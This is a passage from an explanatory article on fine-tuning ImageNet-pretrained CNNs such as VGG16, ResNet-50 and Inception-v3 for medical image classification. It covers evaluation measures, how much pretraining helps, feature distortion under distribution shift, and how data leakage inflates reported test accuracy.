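# Safety and reliability of medical image classifiers: distribution shift, calibration and fine-tuned pretrained CNNs

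## What is a fine-tuned medical image classifier?

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a photograph of the retina, and returns a score for each diagnosis on a fixed list. Many are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which compute these scores by passing the image through layers of small learned filters. Developers rarely train them from scratch. They take a network that someone else has trained on ImageNet, a set of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and continue training it on medical images. The first stage is called pretraining and the second fine-tuning. *Transfusion* (Raghu et al., 2019) described this combination as the de facto method for medical imaging, used for tasks ranging from identifying eye disease and skin cancer to judging the quality of embryos for IVF.

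The medical collections are much smaller than ImageNet. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, fine-tuned networks on four public ones: BUSI, with 780 breast ultrasound images; a set of 5,586 chest X-rays of children, for detecting pneumonia; HAM10000, with 10,015 close-up photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven classes; and 109,309 cross-sectional scans of the retina. Another popular set, from the APTOS 2019 competition, has 3,662 graded retinal photographs. The set of 109,309 scans is unusually large. Kim, Cosa-Linan and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer learning for medical image classification*, reviewed 121 studies published up to the end of 2020, and most used no more than 600 images or patients.

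### From a photograph to a decision

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina. This disease is called diabetic retinopathy, and one sign of it is small red dots in a photograph of the back of the eye. Specialists grade the disease on a five-point scale. The more severe grades are "referable", meaning that the patient needs to see a specialist promptly. Suppose a classifier built on ResNet-50, a common choice of network, has to sort photographs into referable and non-referable.

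The photograph first has to be resized to fit the network. Raghu and colleagues worked with retinal images of 587 × 587 pixels, while ResNet-50 normally takes 224 × 224. *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) uses a typical procedure, which shrinks each image until its shorter side measures 232 pixels, rescales the pixel values by ImageNet's mean and standard deviation, and crops the result to 224 × 224. In a 587-pixel photograph, this reduces a red dot five pixels wide to about two pixels, so some of the evidence may be lost before the image reaches the network.

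The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each with a 7 × 7 patch of weights for every color. The computer lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. This operation, called convolution, produces a map with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network then sets all negative values to zero. Without a non-linear step like this, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

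Next, the network applies pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood of the map. This halves the map's width and makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. Later layers apply their filters to these maps instead of to the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. In ResNet-50, the maps shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 while their number grows from 256 to 2,048. Finally, the network averages each map into one number, so that 2,048 numbers represent the photograph.

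The output layer turns them into scores. For each class it multiplies the 2,048 numbers by a set of learned weights and adds up the products, together with a constant. The resulting raw score is a logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to zₙ of the n classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

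If the logit for "referable" is 0.4 and the logit for "non-referable" is 1.8, the exponentials are 1.49 and 6.05, and the first class gets 1.49 / 7.54, or about 20%. (Many two-class networks have a single output and a sigmoid function instead, which comes to the same thing.)

To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to choose an operating threshold, the score above which a case counts as positive. A patient with a score of 20% goes home if the threshold is 50%, but goes to a specialist if it is 15%. The choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless referral, and the network contains no information about that. The softmax formula also doesn't ensure that one in five patients with a score of 20% has referable disease. This agreement between scores and outcomes is called calibration, and only a comparison with actual outcomes can establish it.

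### VGG16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3

Three designs recur in the medical literature. The oldest and simplest is VGG16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It is a plain stack of thirteen convolutional layers with pooling in between, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every input has a weight to every output. All the convolutional layers use 3 × 3 filters, because several small filters in sequence can replace a large one. Three 3 × 3 layers cover the same area as a single 7 × 7 layer, but for C channels they need 27C² weights instead of 49C², and they add two more non-linear steps. VGG16 still has 138 million parameters (the weights and constants learned in training). About 103 million of them are in the first fully connected layer, which connects 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs.

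Soon afterward, adding more layers stopped improving accuracy. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, and the 34-layer network had a higher error rate (28.5%) than the 18-layer one (27.9%). Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also did worse on its training images. In principle, a 34-layer network can match an 18-layer one if its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find that solution. To make it easier to find, they added a skip connection around every few layers, so that a block with input x outputs F(x) + x and its layers have to learn only the correction F(x). Where no correction helps, training can push the weights toward zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer member of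 this family.

Google researchers introduced Inception-v3 in the same month, in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015). They built it from modules that process the same input in parallel branches with different filter sizes, then join the outputs. The network can therefore detect fine and coarse patterns at the same depth. They also replaced each 5 × 5 filter of an earlier version with two 3 × 3 filters, which together need 28% less computation.

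The parameter count depends a little on the number of classes, since a 1,000-class output layer has many parameters. The two-class counts below come from *A systematic benchmarking of deep transfer learning architectures and optimization strategies* (Dadhirao, Kamireddy and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the networks to lung ultrasound.

| Network | First published | Design | Usual input | Parameters, 1,000 classes | Parameters, 2 classes |
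|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | September 2014 | Plain stack of 3 × 3 filters | 224 × 224 | 138 million | 134.3 million |
| ResNet-50 | December 2015 | Skip connections | 224 × 224 | 25.6 million | 23.6 million |
| Inception-v3 | December 2015 | Parallel filter sizes | 299 × 299 | under 25 million | 21.8 million |

Convenience and precedent probably did more than medical merit to make these networks standard. Simonyan and Zisserman released their trained weights, and Keras, a neural network library, downloads pretrained weights for all three networks automatically. *A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Litjens, Kooi and colleagues, 2017) found contradictory evidence on how best to adapt a pretrained network. For guidance, it pointed to two prominent papers that had fine-tuned Inception-v3 to nearly the level of human experts. Inception was the most used family in the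 review by Kim and colleagues, with 26 studies. VGG had ten studies and ResNet five, which surprised the reviewers because ResNet is smaller and more accurate on ImageNet. They suggested that people find VGG's plain stack of layers easier to understand.

All three designs date from 2014 and 2015. Among the newer ones, EfficientNet (2019) is a family of CNNs whose depth, width and input size grow together. Vision transformers (2020) cut the image into patches and process these as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. ConvNeXt (2022) is a CNN that borrows design choices from transformers. Researchers still use the older networks. The comparison by Dadhirao and colleagues, published in November 2026, covered thirteen architectures, all from 2018 or earlier. Newer designs are also not always better on medical images. Hekler and colleagues got more accurate results from ResNet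 and ConvNeXt than from two transformers on all four of their medical datasets.

### The fine-tuning recipe

Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of labeled images through the network and calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The network gave the retinal photograph above a 20% probability of being referable, so the loss is about 1.6 if the photograph is referable and 0.2 if it is not. The computer then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it a little. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and one pass through all training images is called an epoch.

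Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. The first step is to replace the output layer, because its 1,000 classes are kinds of everyday object. In ResNet-50, this removes about two million parameters. A new two-class layer has 4,098 parameters, which start at random values.

Next, the developer freezes all the other layers and trains the new output layer alone for a few epochs. While the output layer is still random, its errors are large and a poor measure of the quality of the filters below, so using them to update those filters could undo the pretraining. The Keras guide *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* gives this reason for freezing.

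Once the new layer works reasonably well, the developer unfreezes the other layers and continues training at a low learning rate. Hekler and colleagues used higher rates for layers nearer the output and the lowest rates for the earliest layers, whose edge and texture filters are the most likely to suit any kind of image.

Developers also have to decide when to stop training. A network with 24 million parameters trained on 780 images can keep improving on those images long after it has stopped improving on new ones. Developers therefore set aside some images as validation data, check performance on them after every epoch, and stop when it no longer improves. Davila and colleagues allowed up to 50 epochs but stopped after five without improvement. A third group of images, the test set, should not be used for any of these choices.

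Some developers stop after the second step and keep the pretrained layers as a frozen encoder. Kim and colleagues recommended starting this way and saw no loss of predictive power, but they compared published scores from different studies on different diseases, which is weak evidence. Davila and colleagues tested eight strategies on the same data, with three networks and eight tasks, and the frozen encoder usually performed worse. On a large set of chest X-rays, ResNet-50 reached an AUC (a measure of ranking, explained below) of 80% with frozen layers and 88% with full fine-tuning. The two-stage recipe beat immediate fine-tuning of all layers in more than half of the cases, but no strategy was best in every case. Some of the differences are also very small in absolute terms. For example, the 11% gain reported for one method on breast tissue slides meant 30 correct answers instead of 27 on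 40 evaluation images.

### Measuring ranking and decisions

Accuracy, the share of images that a classifier gets right, is the most familiar measure, but it is a poor one when disease is rare. In one of the collections that Davila and colleagues used, 1.8% of the skin lesions were melanomas. Their fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 was right on 98.0% of the images, but a program that called every lesion benign would do at least as well.

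Four counts describe performance better: true positives (TP, diseased cases above the threshold), false negatives (FN, diseased cases below it), true negatives (TN, healthy cases below it) and false positives (FP, healthy cases above it). Sensitivity is TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased cases that the classifier detects. Specificity is TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy cases that it correctly labels as healthy. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity or leaves it unchanged, and reduces specificity or leaves it unchanged, so neither figure is very informative alone.

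The AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. It measures discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly, and depends only on the order of the scores. The melanoma network with 98.0% accuracy had an AUC of only 74%. With frozen layers, the same network had an accuracy of 86% and an AUC of 85%, so it was much better at ranking melanomas above harmless lesions despite its lower accuracy.

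A patient with a positive result wants to know something else again, namely how likely it is that the result is right. This is the positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom half are ill. It flags 450 of the 500 ill patients and 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so a positive result is right 90% of the time. Now let the prevalence be 2%, as it might be in screening. The classifier flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of 116 positive results are right, or about 16%, although the classifier is exactly as good as before. (A negative result has meanwhile become very reassuring, with two missed cases among 884.)

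The prevalence of a disease in a public dataset depends on how the dataset was assembled. About two thirds of the frames (455 of 681) in the lung ultrasound dataset that Dadhirao and colleagues used show COVID-19, a proportion few clinics see. Predictive values measured on such a dataset therefore don't apply to most clinics, even if sensitivity and specificity do.

A classifier can be unreliable in its ranking or in its probabilities, and it can have one fault without the other. If all the retinal network's logits were doubled, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change, but the photograph that scored 20% would now score 6%. If the true risk was 20%, a doctor who relied on the new score would underestimate it more than threefold. Rescaling the scores would correct this error. But if a network scores healthy eyes above diseased ones, perhaps because the photographs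 come from an unfamiliar camera, rescaling leaves them in the wrong order, and any threshold low enough to catch the diseased eyes also flags the healthy ones.

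## What does pretraining on everyday photographs contribute?

Developers who fine-tune an ImageNet network assume that filters learned from photographs of dogs and teapots are also useful for retinal images and X-rays. This is plausible for the early layers, which detect edges and textures, but less so for later layers. An everyday photograph usually has one large subject, while the evidence for a disease may be a few red dots or a faint white patch. A network that starts from random weights can also learn edge filters, given enough medical images. How much pretraining helps therefore has to be tested, and researchers have reached quite different answers.

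### Training from scratch

Raghu and colleagues trained the same networks from random weights and from ImageNet weights. They used two collections, each with more than 200,000 training images. One was the retinal photographs, in which the networks had to detect referable diabetic retinopathy, and the other was CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays. They tested ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and simple CNNs of their own with only four or five convolutional layers. The table gives AUCs on the retinal task.

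| Network | Parameters | All images, random start | All images, ImageNet start | 5,000 images, random start | 5,000 images, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6% | 96.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Large simple CNN | 8.5 million | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Smallest simple CNN | 1.1 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | not tested | not tested |

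When the networks were trained on all the images, pretraining made almost no difference, and a network with a twentieth of ResNet-50's parameters scored within a point of it. On chest X-rays, pretraining raised ResNet-50's AUC for edema from 88.3% to 88.9% and lowered it for consolidation from 85.5% to 84.4%, but repeated runs of the same network varied by about as much.

With 5,000 images, ResNet-50 gained 2.4 points from pretraining and the simple CNN only 0.3. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly helps networks that are too large for the data. Their figures only partly support this. The simple CNN beat ResNet-50 when both started from random weights, but the pretrained ResNet-50 beat both. ResNet-50's gain from pretraining shrank to 1.5 points with 10,000 images and 0.1 points with 100,000. Most of the medical studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed had far fewer than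 5,000 images.

More recent work on smaller collections finds a clearer benefit. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026), in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, trained five CNNs, including ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, on 944 chest CT images, 6,000 brain MRI slices and 4,083 X-rays of bones, repeating each experiment ten times. ImageNet weights beat random weights by a statistically significant margin in all 15 combinations of network and task. Some of the gaps probably exaggerate the value of the learned filters. One network with random weights never exceeded 25% accuracy, the level of chance, on the four-class CT task. A different learning rate might have fixed this failure to train, but the team used the same rate for every set of starting weights.

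*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) reports that pretraining improved results on retinal images by 9% to 18% on three tasks with color photographs, and by 5% on cross-sectional scans, which are gray and look less like ImageNet images. The gains were largest on the hardest tasks. They are much larger than the 0.3 points that ResNet-50 gained on the full retinal set, most likely because of the difference in the amount of training data.

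### Which parts does the network reuse?

A benefit from pretraining doesn't prove that the network reuses what it learned from photographs. To test for reuse, Raghu and colleagues had to compare the inner layers of different networks. Matching the layers filter by filter doesn't work, because two networks can detect the same patterns with filters in a different order, or split one pattern among several filters.

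They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which avoids this problem. Both networks process the same images, and each filter's outputs in a given layer form a long list of numbers. CCA finds a weighted sum of one network's lists and a weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then finds another such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The similarity score is the average correlation across the pairs. It is high if the two layers contain roughly the same information, even if they divide it differently among their filters.

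Two ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had a similarity of 0.87 in the first layer, compared with 0.65 for two networks that started from different random weights. In the last block of layers, the scores were 0.31 and 0.28, so starting from the same ImageNet weights made hardly any difference to similarity near the output.

But similarity alone can mislead. The lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed little in training even when they started from random weights, presumably because such a large network can solve the task without adjusting them. So Raghu and colleagues also copied the pretrained weights for only the lowest layers, set the rest at random and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91%. Copying the first layer gave the largest single gain in speed. Training was just as fast when they replaced that layer's pretrained weights with artificial edge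 filters, computed from a formula for striped patches at various angles.

Another experiment replaced the pretrained weights in each layer with random weights that had the same mean and variance. This removed the learned patterns and kept only the typical size of the weights, but it still sped up training considerably. With 10,000 retinal images, it also raised ResNet-50's AUC from 93.3% to 94.4%, compared with 94.8% for the real ImageNet weights. On this task, about three quarters of the benefit therefore came from well-scaled weights rather than from patterns learned from photographs.

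### Larger networks and more photographs

ImageNet and ResNet-50 are small by current standards, and larger datasets and models might transfer better. A Google team (Mustafa, Loh and colleagues, 2021) tested this in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging* using Big Transfer (BiT), a family of modified ResNets with 24 to 380 million parameters. Google had pretrained them on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million labeled images. The team fine-tuned the models on British mammograms, CheXpert and photographs of skin conditions. It then tested them on held-out images from the same source (an internal test) and on images from elsewhere (an external test): American mammograms, chest X-rays from another hospital, and photographs from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

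Each cell below gives the internal result, then the external one. The figures are AUCs for mammograms and X-rays and accuracies for skin conditions.

| Network and pretraining images | Mammograms | Chest X-rays | Skin conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, 1.3 million | 85.9%, 73.0% | 76.2%, 75.0% | 58.7%, 22.3% |
| Smallest BiT, 1.3 million | 86.6%, 71.8% | 76.5%, 72.8% | 59.3%, 23.6% |
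| Largest BiT, 1.3 million | 86.8%, 73.9% | 76.9%, 75.6% | 62.0%, 27.7% |
| Largest BiT, 300 million | 87.1%, 74.5% | 77.4%, 76.9% | 64.0%, 28.6% |

The largest network with the most pretraining was the best on every test. It also needed less medical data, matching the ordinary ResNet-50 with 62% of the mammograms, 41% of the X-rays and 30% of the skin cases. Its later layers changed less in fine-tuning than those of smaller networks, which may mean that large-scale pretraining produces complex features worth keeping as well as edge filters. A few example images scored by BiT networks of the smallest size showed no sign of shortcuts. The scale of pretraining had little effect on calibration.

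Every network in the study was pretrained, so these results don't refute Raghu and colleagues. They show that more pretraining works better than less, but part of the gain isn't due to the extra photographs. On the external skin images, the largest network was 6.3 points better than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it was already 5.4 points better when both were pretrained on the same 1.3 million images. On the external X-rays, the extra photographs accounted for most of the gain (1.3 of 1.9 points).

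The smallest BiT network beat the ordinary ResNet-50 on all three internal tests but did worse on the external mammograms and X-rays, so a developer with only internal images would have chosen the wrong network. The gains from pretraining are also small compared with the losses from changing hospitals. Even the best network lost 12.6 points of AUC between British and American mammograms.

Rajaraman, Zamzmi and colleagues go further in *Uncovering the effects of model initialization on deep model generalization*, crediting ImageNet weights with better performance on external data. They trained VGG16 to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays of adults and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. On the internal test, the network scored 0.72 with ImageNet weights and 0.67 with random ones, and ImageNet weights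 halved the training time. But the external results, on adults from Indiana and on children, cover only networks that started from ImageNet weights, so they can't show that random weights would have done worse.

The same team combined several trained networks into one by averaging their corresponding weights. On the internal test, this raised the best coefficient from 0.726 to 0.731, well within the margin of error. The team also combined two networks by merging their outputs through an extra trained layer. This ensemble had an internal sensitivity of 92.0%, compared with 89.0% for the single network the team chose as its baseline, and the team reports higher sensitivity on external images too. However, the ensemble's two networks had slightly higher internal sensitivities on their own, at 92.3% and 92.4%.

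### How much of the network to retrain

Developers must also decide how many of the pretrained weights to change. Davila and colleagues found that this choice greatly affected their results for ResNet-50. In gradual unfreezing, training starts with the last layers and adds earlier ones block by block. The two-stage method trains the output layer first and then all the layers together.

| Task and measure | Frozen encoder | Gradual unfreezing | Two-stage recipe | Full fine-tuning |
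|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 79.9% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Surgical instruments, AUC | 84.6% | 92.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| Brain tumors on MRI, accuracy | 90.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Wrist X-rays, accuracy | 75.5% | 81.8% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| Breast tissue slides, accuracy | 62.5% | 70.8% | 69.2% | 70.0% |
| Melanoma, AUC | 85.4% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 73.5% |

In the first five rows, a frozen encoder scores between 4 and 10 points below full fine-tuning, while the other three methods are usually within a point or two of each other. ImageNet features evidently need adjustment to be good enough for these tasks.

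Melanoma is the exception. The set has only 584 melanomas, and a network that can change all its weights may memorize them instead of learning what they have in common. DenseNet-121, another common CNN, also did better with a frozen encoder (AUC 86.1%) than with full fine-tuning (71.3%). But VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG16, did better with full fine-tuning (83.2%) than with a frozen encoder (70.2%), so having few positive cases isn't a reliable reason to freeze the encoder.

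Davila and colleagues also tried subtler methods. One adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their pretrained values. Another, Auto-RGN, gives each layer its own learning rate, which is higher where the gradient is large relative to the weights. Auto-RGN gave the best result of all on shoulder X-rays with VGG-19, but on breast tissue it cut the same network's accuracy from 69% to 53%. A developer can't know in advance which method will work, so they have to compare them on validation data.

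### How fine-tuning can distort useful features

All the scores in the last table come from internal tests, and the ranking may differ on external images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed mathematically how full fine-tuning can damage a good pretrained network, even though it fits the training data better.

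For example, suppose the correct score for two signs of disease, x₁ and x₂, is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained layer computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so it already combines the signs in the right proportion. The output layer multiplies this feature by a weight v, which starts at zero. No patient at the training hospital has the second sign, so x₂ is always zero there.

With a frozen encoder, training changes only v, raising it to 2, and the model then scores every patient correctly, including those with the second sign. With full fine-tuning, v and b₁ grow together until their product is 2, which happens at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60 if the steps are small. The weight b₂ stays at 1 because its gradient is proportional to x₂, which is always zero in training. The model fits the training hospital perfectly, but it multiplies the second sign by 1.25 instead of 2. At another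 hospital, a patient who has only the second sign would get a score more than a third too low.

The damage occurs because the output layer starts from a poor value and the features change to compensate. In the two-stage recipe, the first stage brings v to 2, which leaves no error, so fine-tuning does not change b₁. In a real network some error remains, so the features still change, but less. On one of their image sets, Kumar and colleagues found that the two-stage recipe changed the features about twenty times less than immediate full fine-tuning did.

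The theory was tested on ten pairs of image sets in which the training and test images differed, for example sketches for training and photographs for testing.

| Method | Average accuracy, same source | Average accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Two-stage recipe | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The frozen encoder beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets, and the other two were close replicas of the training data. Stopping training earlier didn't close the gap. Even with the stopping point chosen using the shifted images themselves, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the frozen encoder. The closest parallel to a new hospital is a set of satellite images, with training on North America and testing on Africa and Europe. Full fine-tuning was 7 points ahead of the frozen encoder on the North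 American images but almost 5 points behind on the African and European ones.

None of the ten pairs is medical, and the theory applies only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. When Kumar and colleagues used an older, weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning could do better on shifted images too. Most of their networks were pretrained on unlabeled or captioned images, while medical CNNs usually start from ImageNet labels. Frozen ImageNet features do poorly on chest X-rays, so distorting them may do less harm in a medical CNN. Still, the two-stage recipe takes hardly more computation than full fine-tuning and did about as well or better on most of Davila's ResNet-50 tasks, so it is a sensible default.

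### Fine-tuned CNNs against foundation models

Foundation models are large networks pretrained on very many images, often without labels, and meant for reuse on many tasks. Most are vision transformers. *Rethinking Foundation Models for Medical Image Classification through a Benchmark Study* (Wu and Papież, 2025) compared eight pretrained transformers with four CNNs on the twelve image collections of MedMNIST, a standard medical benchmark. The transformers did better in most of the comparisons. On skin lesions, the best model was DINOv2, which Meta pretrained on 142 million unlabeled images. Its accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 88.1% for the best CNN, EfficientNet-B4.

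An earlier benchmark on the same collections had found instead that CNNs are more accurate than transformers when developers fine-tune the whole network. Wu and Papież traced the disagreement to the training procedure. The earlier team had used an initial learning rate of 0.0001 for every network, which suits CNNs, but transformers usually do best at 0.00001. With the lower rate, one transformer's accuracy on breast ultrasound rose from 83.8% to 91.7%. Training every network with the same settings can therefore unintentionally favor one design.

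CNNs did better against transformers on two of the smaller datasets. DenseNet-121 was the most accurate network at detecting pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, with 94.0% against 92.4% for the best transformer, although DINOv2 ranked the patients better (AUC 99.2% against 98.1%). On breast ultrasound (780 images), the best transformer led DenseNet-121 by 0.4 points of accuracy, which is less than one image in a test set of 156. These were internal tests, so they don't show which network would work better at a new hospital.

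The evidence for pretraining on medical images instead of everyday photographs is uneven. Kršul and colleagues also tried weights from two radiology collections, RadImageNet (1.3 million images) and RadiologyNET (1.9 million). ImageNet weights gave the best result in 12 of the 15 combinations. RadiologyNET weights did best in the other three, all on the small chest CT set, and more than half of RadiologyNET's images are CT scans. This fits the finding in *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) that, on chest X-rays, medical pretraining beat pretraining on large general collections only when the medical images closely resembled those of the final task.

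The benefit of pretraining on everyday photographs also depends on how the developer uses the network. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), medical foundation models consistently outperformed general ones on chest X-rays when used as frozen encoders. That makes sense, because freezing an encoder rules out the fine-tuning that could correct features unsuited to the task. But in *Rethinking Domain‐Specific Pretraining by Supervised or Self‐Supervised Learning for Chest Radiograph Classification*, ordinary ImageNet models were better than medical foundation models at choosing which X-rays experts should label first.

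CNNs can fall behind other models as training data increases. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) compared networks on tiny images of single cells. The CNNs' performance leveled off well below that of the best foundation models, and a small transformer built for the task overtook both once it had enough examples. However, the CNNs were much faster, taking at most a few milliseconds per image, while UNI, a foundation model for tissue slides, took about 25.

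General-purpose models that handle both text and images are another option, but a little fine-tuning isn't enough to make them good classifiers. In *LLM is Not All You Need*, Raval (2026) found that a ResNet-50 did better on every medical image task than lightly fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

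## Why do test scores on small image sets mislead?

Papers on fine-tuned CNNs often report accuracies of 97% to 99% on small medical collections. Most of these scores come from internal tests, so they can't show how a network would do at another hospital. Many also overstate how well the network would do on new patients at the same hospital. One reason is data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches training. Another is that developers choose among several models by test score. Even without these faults, a score on 100 images is imprecise.

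### Patients on both sides of the split

An MRI or CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images called slices, and many CNNs classify each slice separately. One patient can contribute dozens of images to a dataset. If a developer shuffles all the images and sets aside a fifth for testing, most patients have slices in both groups. Neighboring slices show nearly the same anatomy with similar noise. A network with millions of parameters can memorize how each training patient's slices look, along with the diagnosis, and then classify that patient's test slices correctly without learning anything about the disease.

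*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* measured how much test accuracy rises when slices from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. In one experiment, the team gave the people in a brain MRI dataset random diagnoses, so that no method could expect to beat 50% on new people. When they split the data by slice, three CNNs (two versions of VGG and a ResNet-18) still reached 95% accuracy on the test set. When they kept all slices of a person together, accuracy was 50%. With the real diagnoses of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, splitting by slice inflated accuracy by 40 to 55 percentage points on the smaller datasets and 25 to 45 on the larger ones.

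In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) made the same comparison for optical coherence tomography, which produces cross-sectional images of tissue at micrometer resolution. They trained one CNN design 50 times for each dataset and type of split.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy, split by image | Accuracy, split by patient or scan |
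|---|---|---|
| AIIMS: breast tissue, cancerous or healthy | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Srinivasan: retina, two diseases or healthy | 89.9% | 60.3% |
| Kermany, version 2: retina, three diseases or healthy | 77.0% | 66.9% |
| Kermany, version 3: same classes | 73.8% | 67.1% |

The breast task shows the smallest gap. Tampu and colleagues attribute this to the task being easier, since a network that can already classify new patients gains little from recognizing patients it saw in training. Version 2 of the Kermany set also came with a ready-made test set that had a 92% overlap with the training set. The network scored 91.1% on that test set, 24 points higher than with a proper split.

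The evidence for lung CT is less direct. *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?* contrasts the very high accuracies in papers that shuffled all images regardless of patient with maximum accuracies of about 75% to 90% in papers that split the data by patient. These papers used different data and methods, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. The public release of one popular lung CT set, with 1,097 images from 110 patients, doesn't record which image belongs to which patient. The *LungCNET* paper, which tested a CNN on this set, split it by image and lists this as a limitation.

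Readers often can't tell how a team split its data. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 publications on dental X-rays. Only four confirmed that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The others split by image or didn't say how they split. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, only two of 44 studies met all three of the reviewers' criteria for credible performance reporting.

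### Copies and augmented images

Public datasets can contain the same image several times, often because somebody merged older collections. A popular brain tumor dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle combines three such collections. Its second version, from February 2026, has 5,600 training and 1,600 test images, and its curator stated that he had removed all duplicates and overlap.

In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) checked whether test images had copies in the training set. For each image they computed a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. They compared the codes under all eight rotations and reflections of a square and confirmed each match by correlating small versions of the two images. They found copies of 1,269 test images (79%) in the training set. An earlier search that ignored rotations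 and reflections had found only 757.

They also matched the tumor images to an original collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients, which records patient identities. Of the 917 test images from this collection, 915 shared a patient with a training image. A separate audit, *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), traced only 201 test images to the same collection, and 192 of them shared a patient with a training image. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) found no exact duplicates in the original collection, so it isn't the source of the copies. Many slices entered the Kaggle set more than once, typically as a mirrored grayscale file and an unmirrored color file.

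To measure the effect, Duong and colleagues trained the same CNNs on the same images, split in two ways. The first split kept together only the copies found in the earlier search, while the second kept together all known copies and all images of a known patient. The stricter split lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks by 3.3 to 3.6 percentage points, to about 94%. Accuracy did not clearly change on images with no known link to the training data, which supports leakage as the cause of the drop.

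On the official test set, the fine-tuned networks correctly classified 98.1% to 99.6% of the images that had a copy in the training set, but only 29.5% to 37.2% of the 87 images that had neither a copy nor a known patient there. Most of those 87 images are gliomas (a type of brain tumor) from a source that contributed no gliomas to the training set. The gap therefore reflects both leakage and a change of source, so using it to measure leakage alone would have been badly misleading.

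Augmentation can also create copies. Developers often enlarge a training set by adding rotated, mirrored or recolored versions of its images. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same image can end up in both the training and test sets. In the Kaggle set, 103 test images have "aug" in their file names, and Duong and colleagues linked 101 of them to training images.

Some datasets lack the patient identities needed to repair the split. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* used one such dataset, a republished Alzheimer's MRI set. The paper shrank the slices to 32 × 32 pixels and found that 91% of the test slices had a similarity of at least 0.99 to a training slice. This check is crude because most brain slices look alike at that size. At a threshold of 0.95, every test slice had a match. The paper therefore treats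 its scores as an upper bound.

### When leakage matters less

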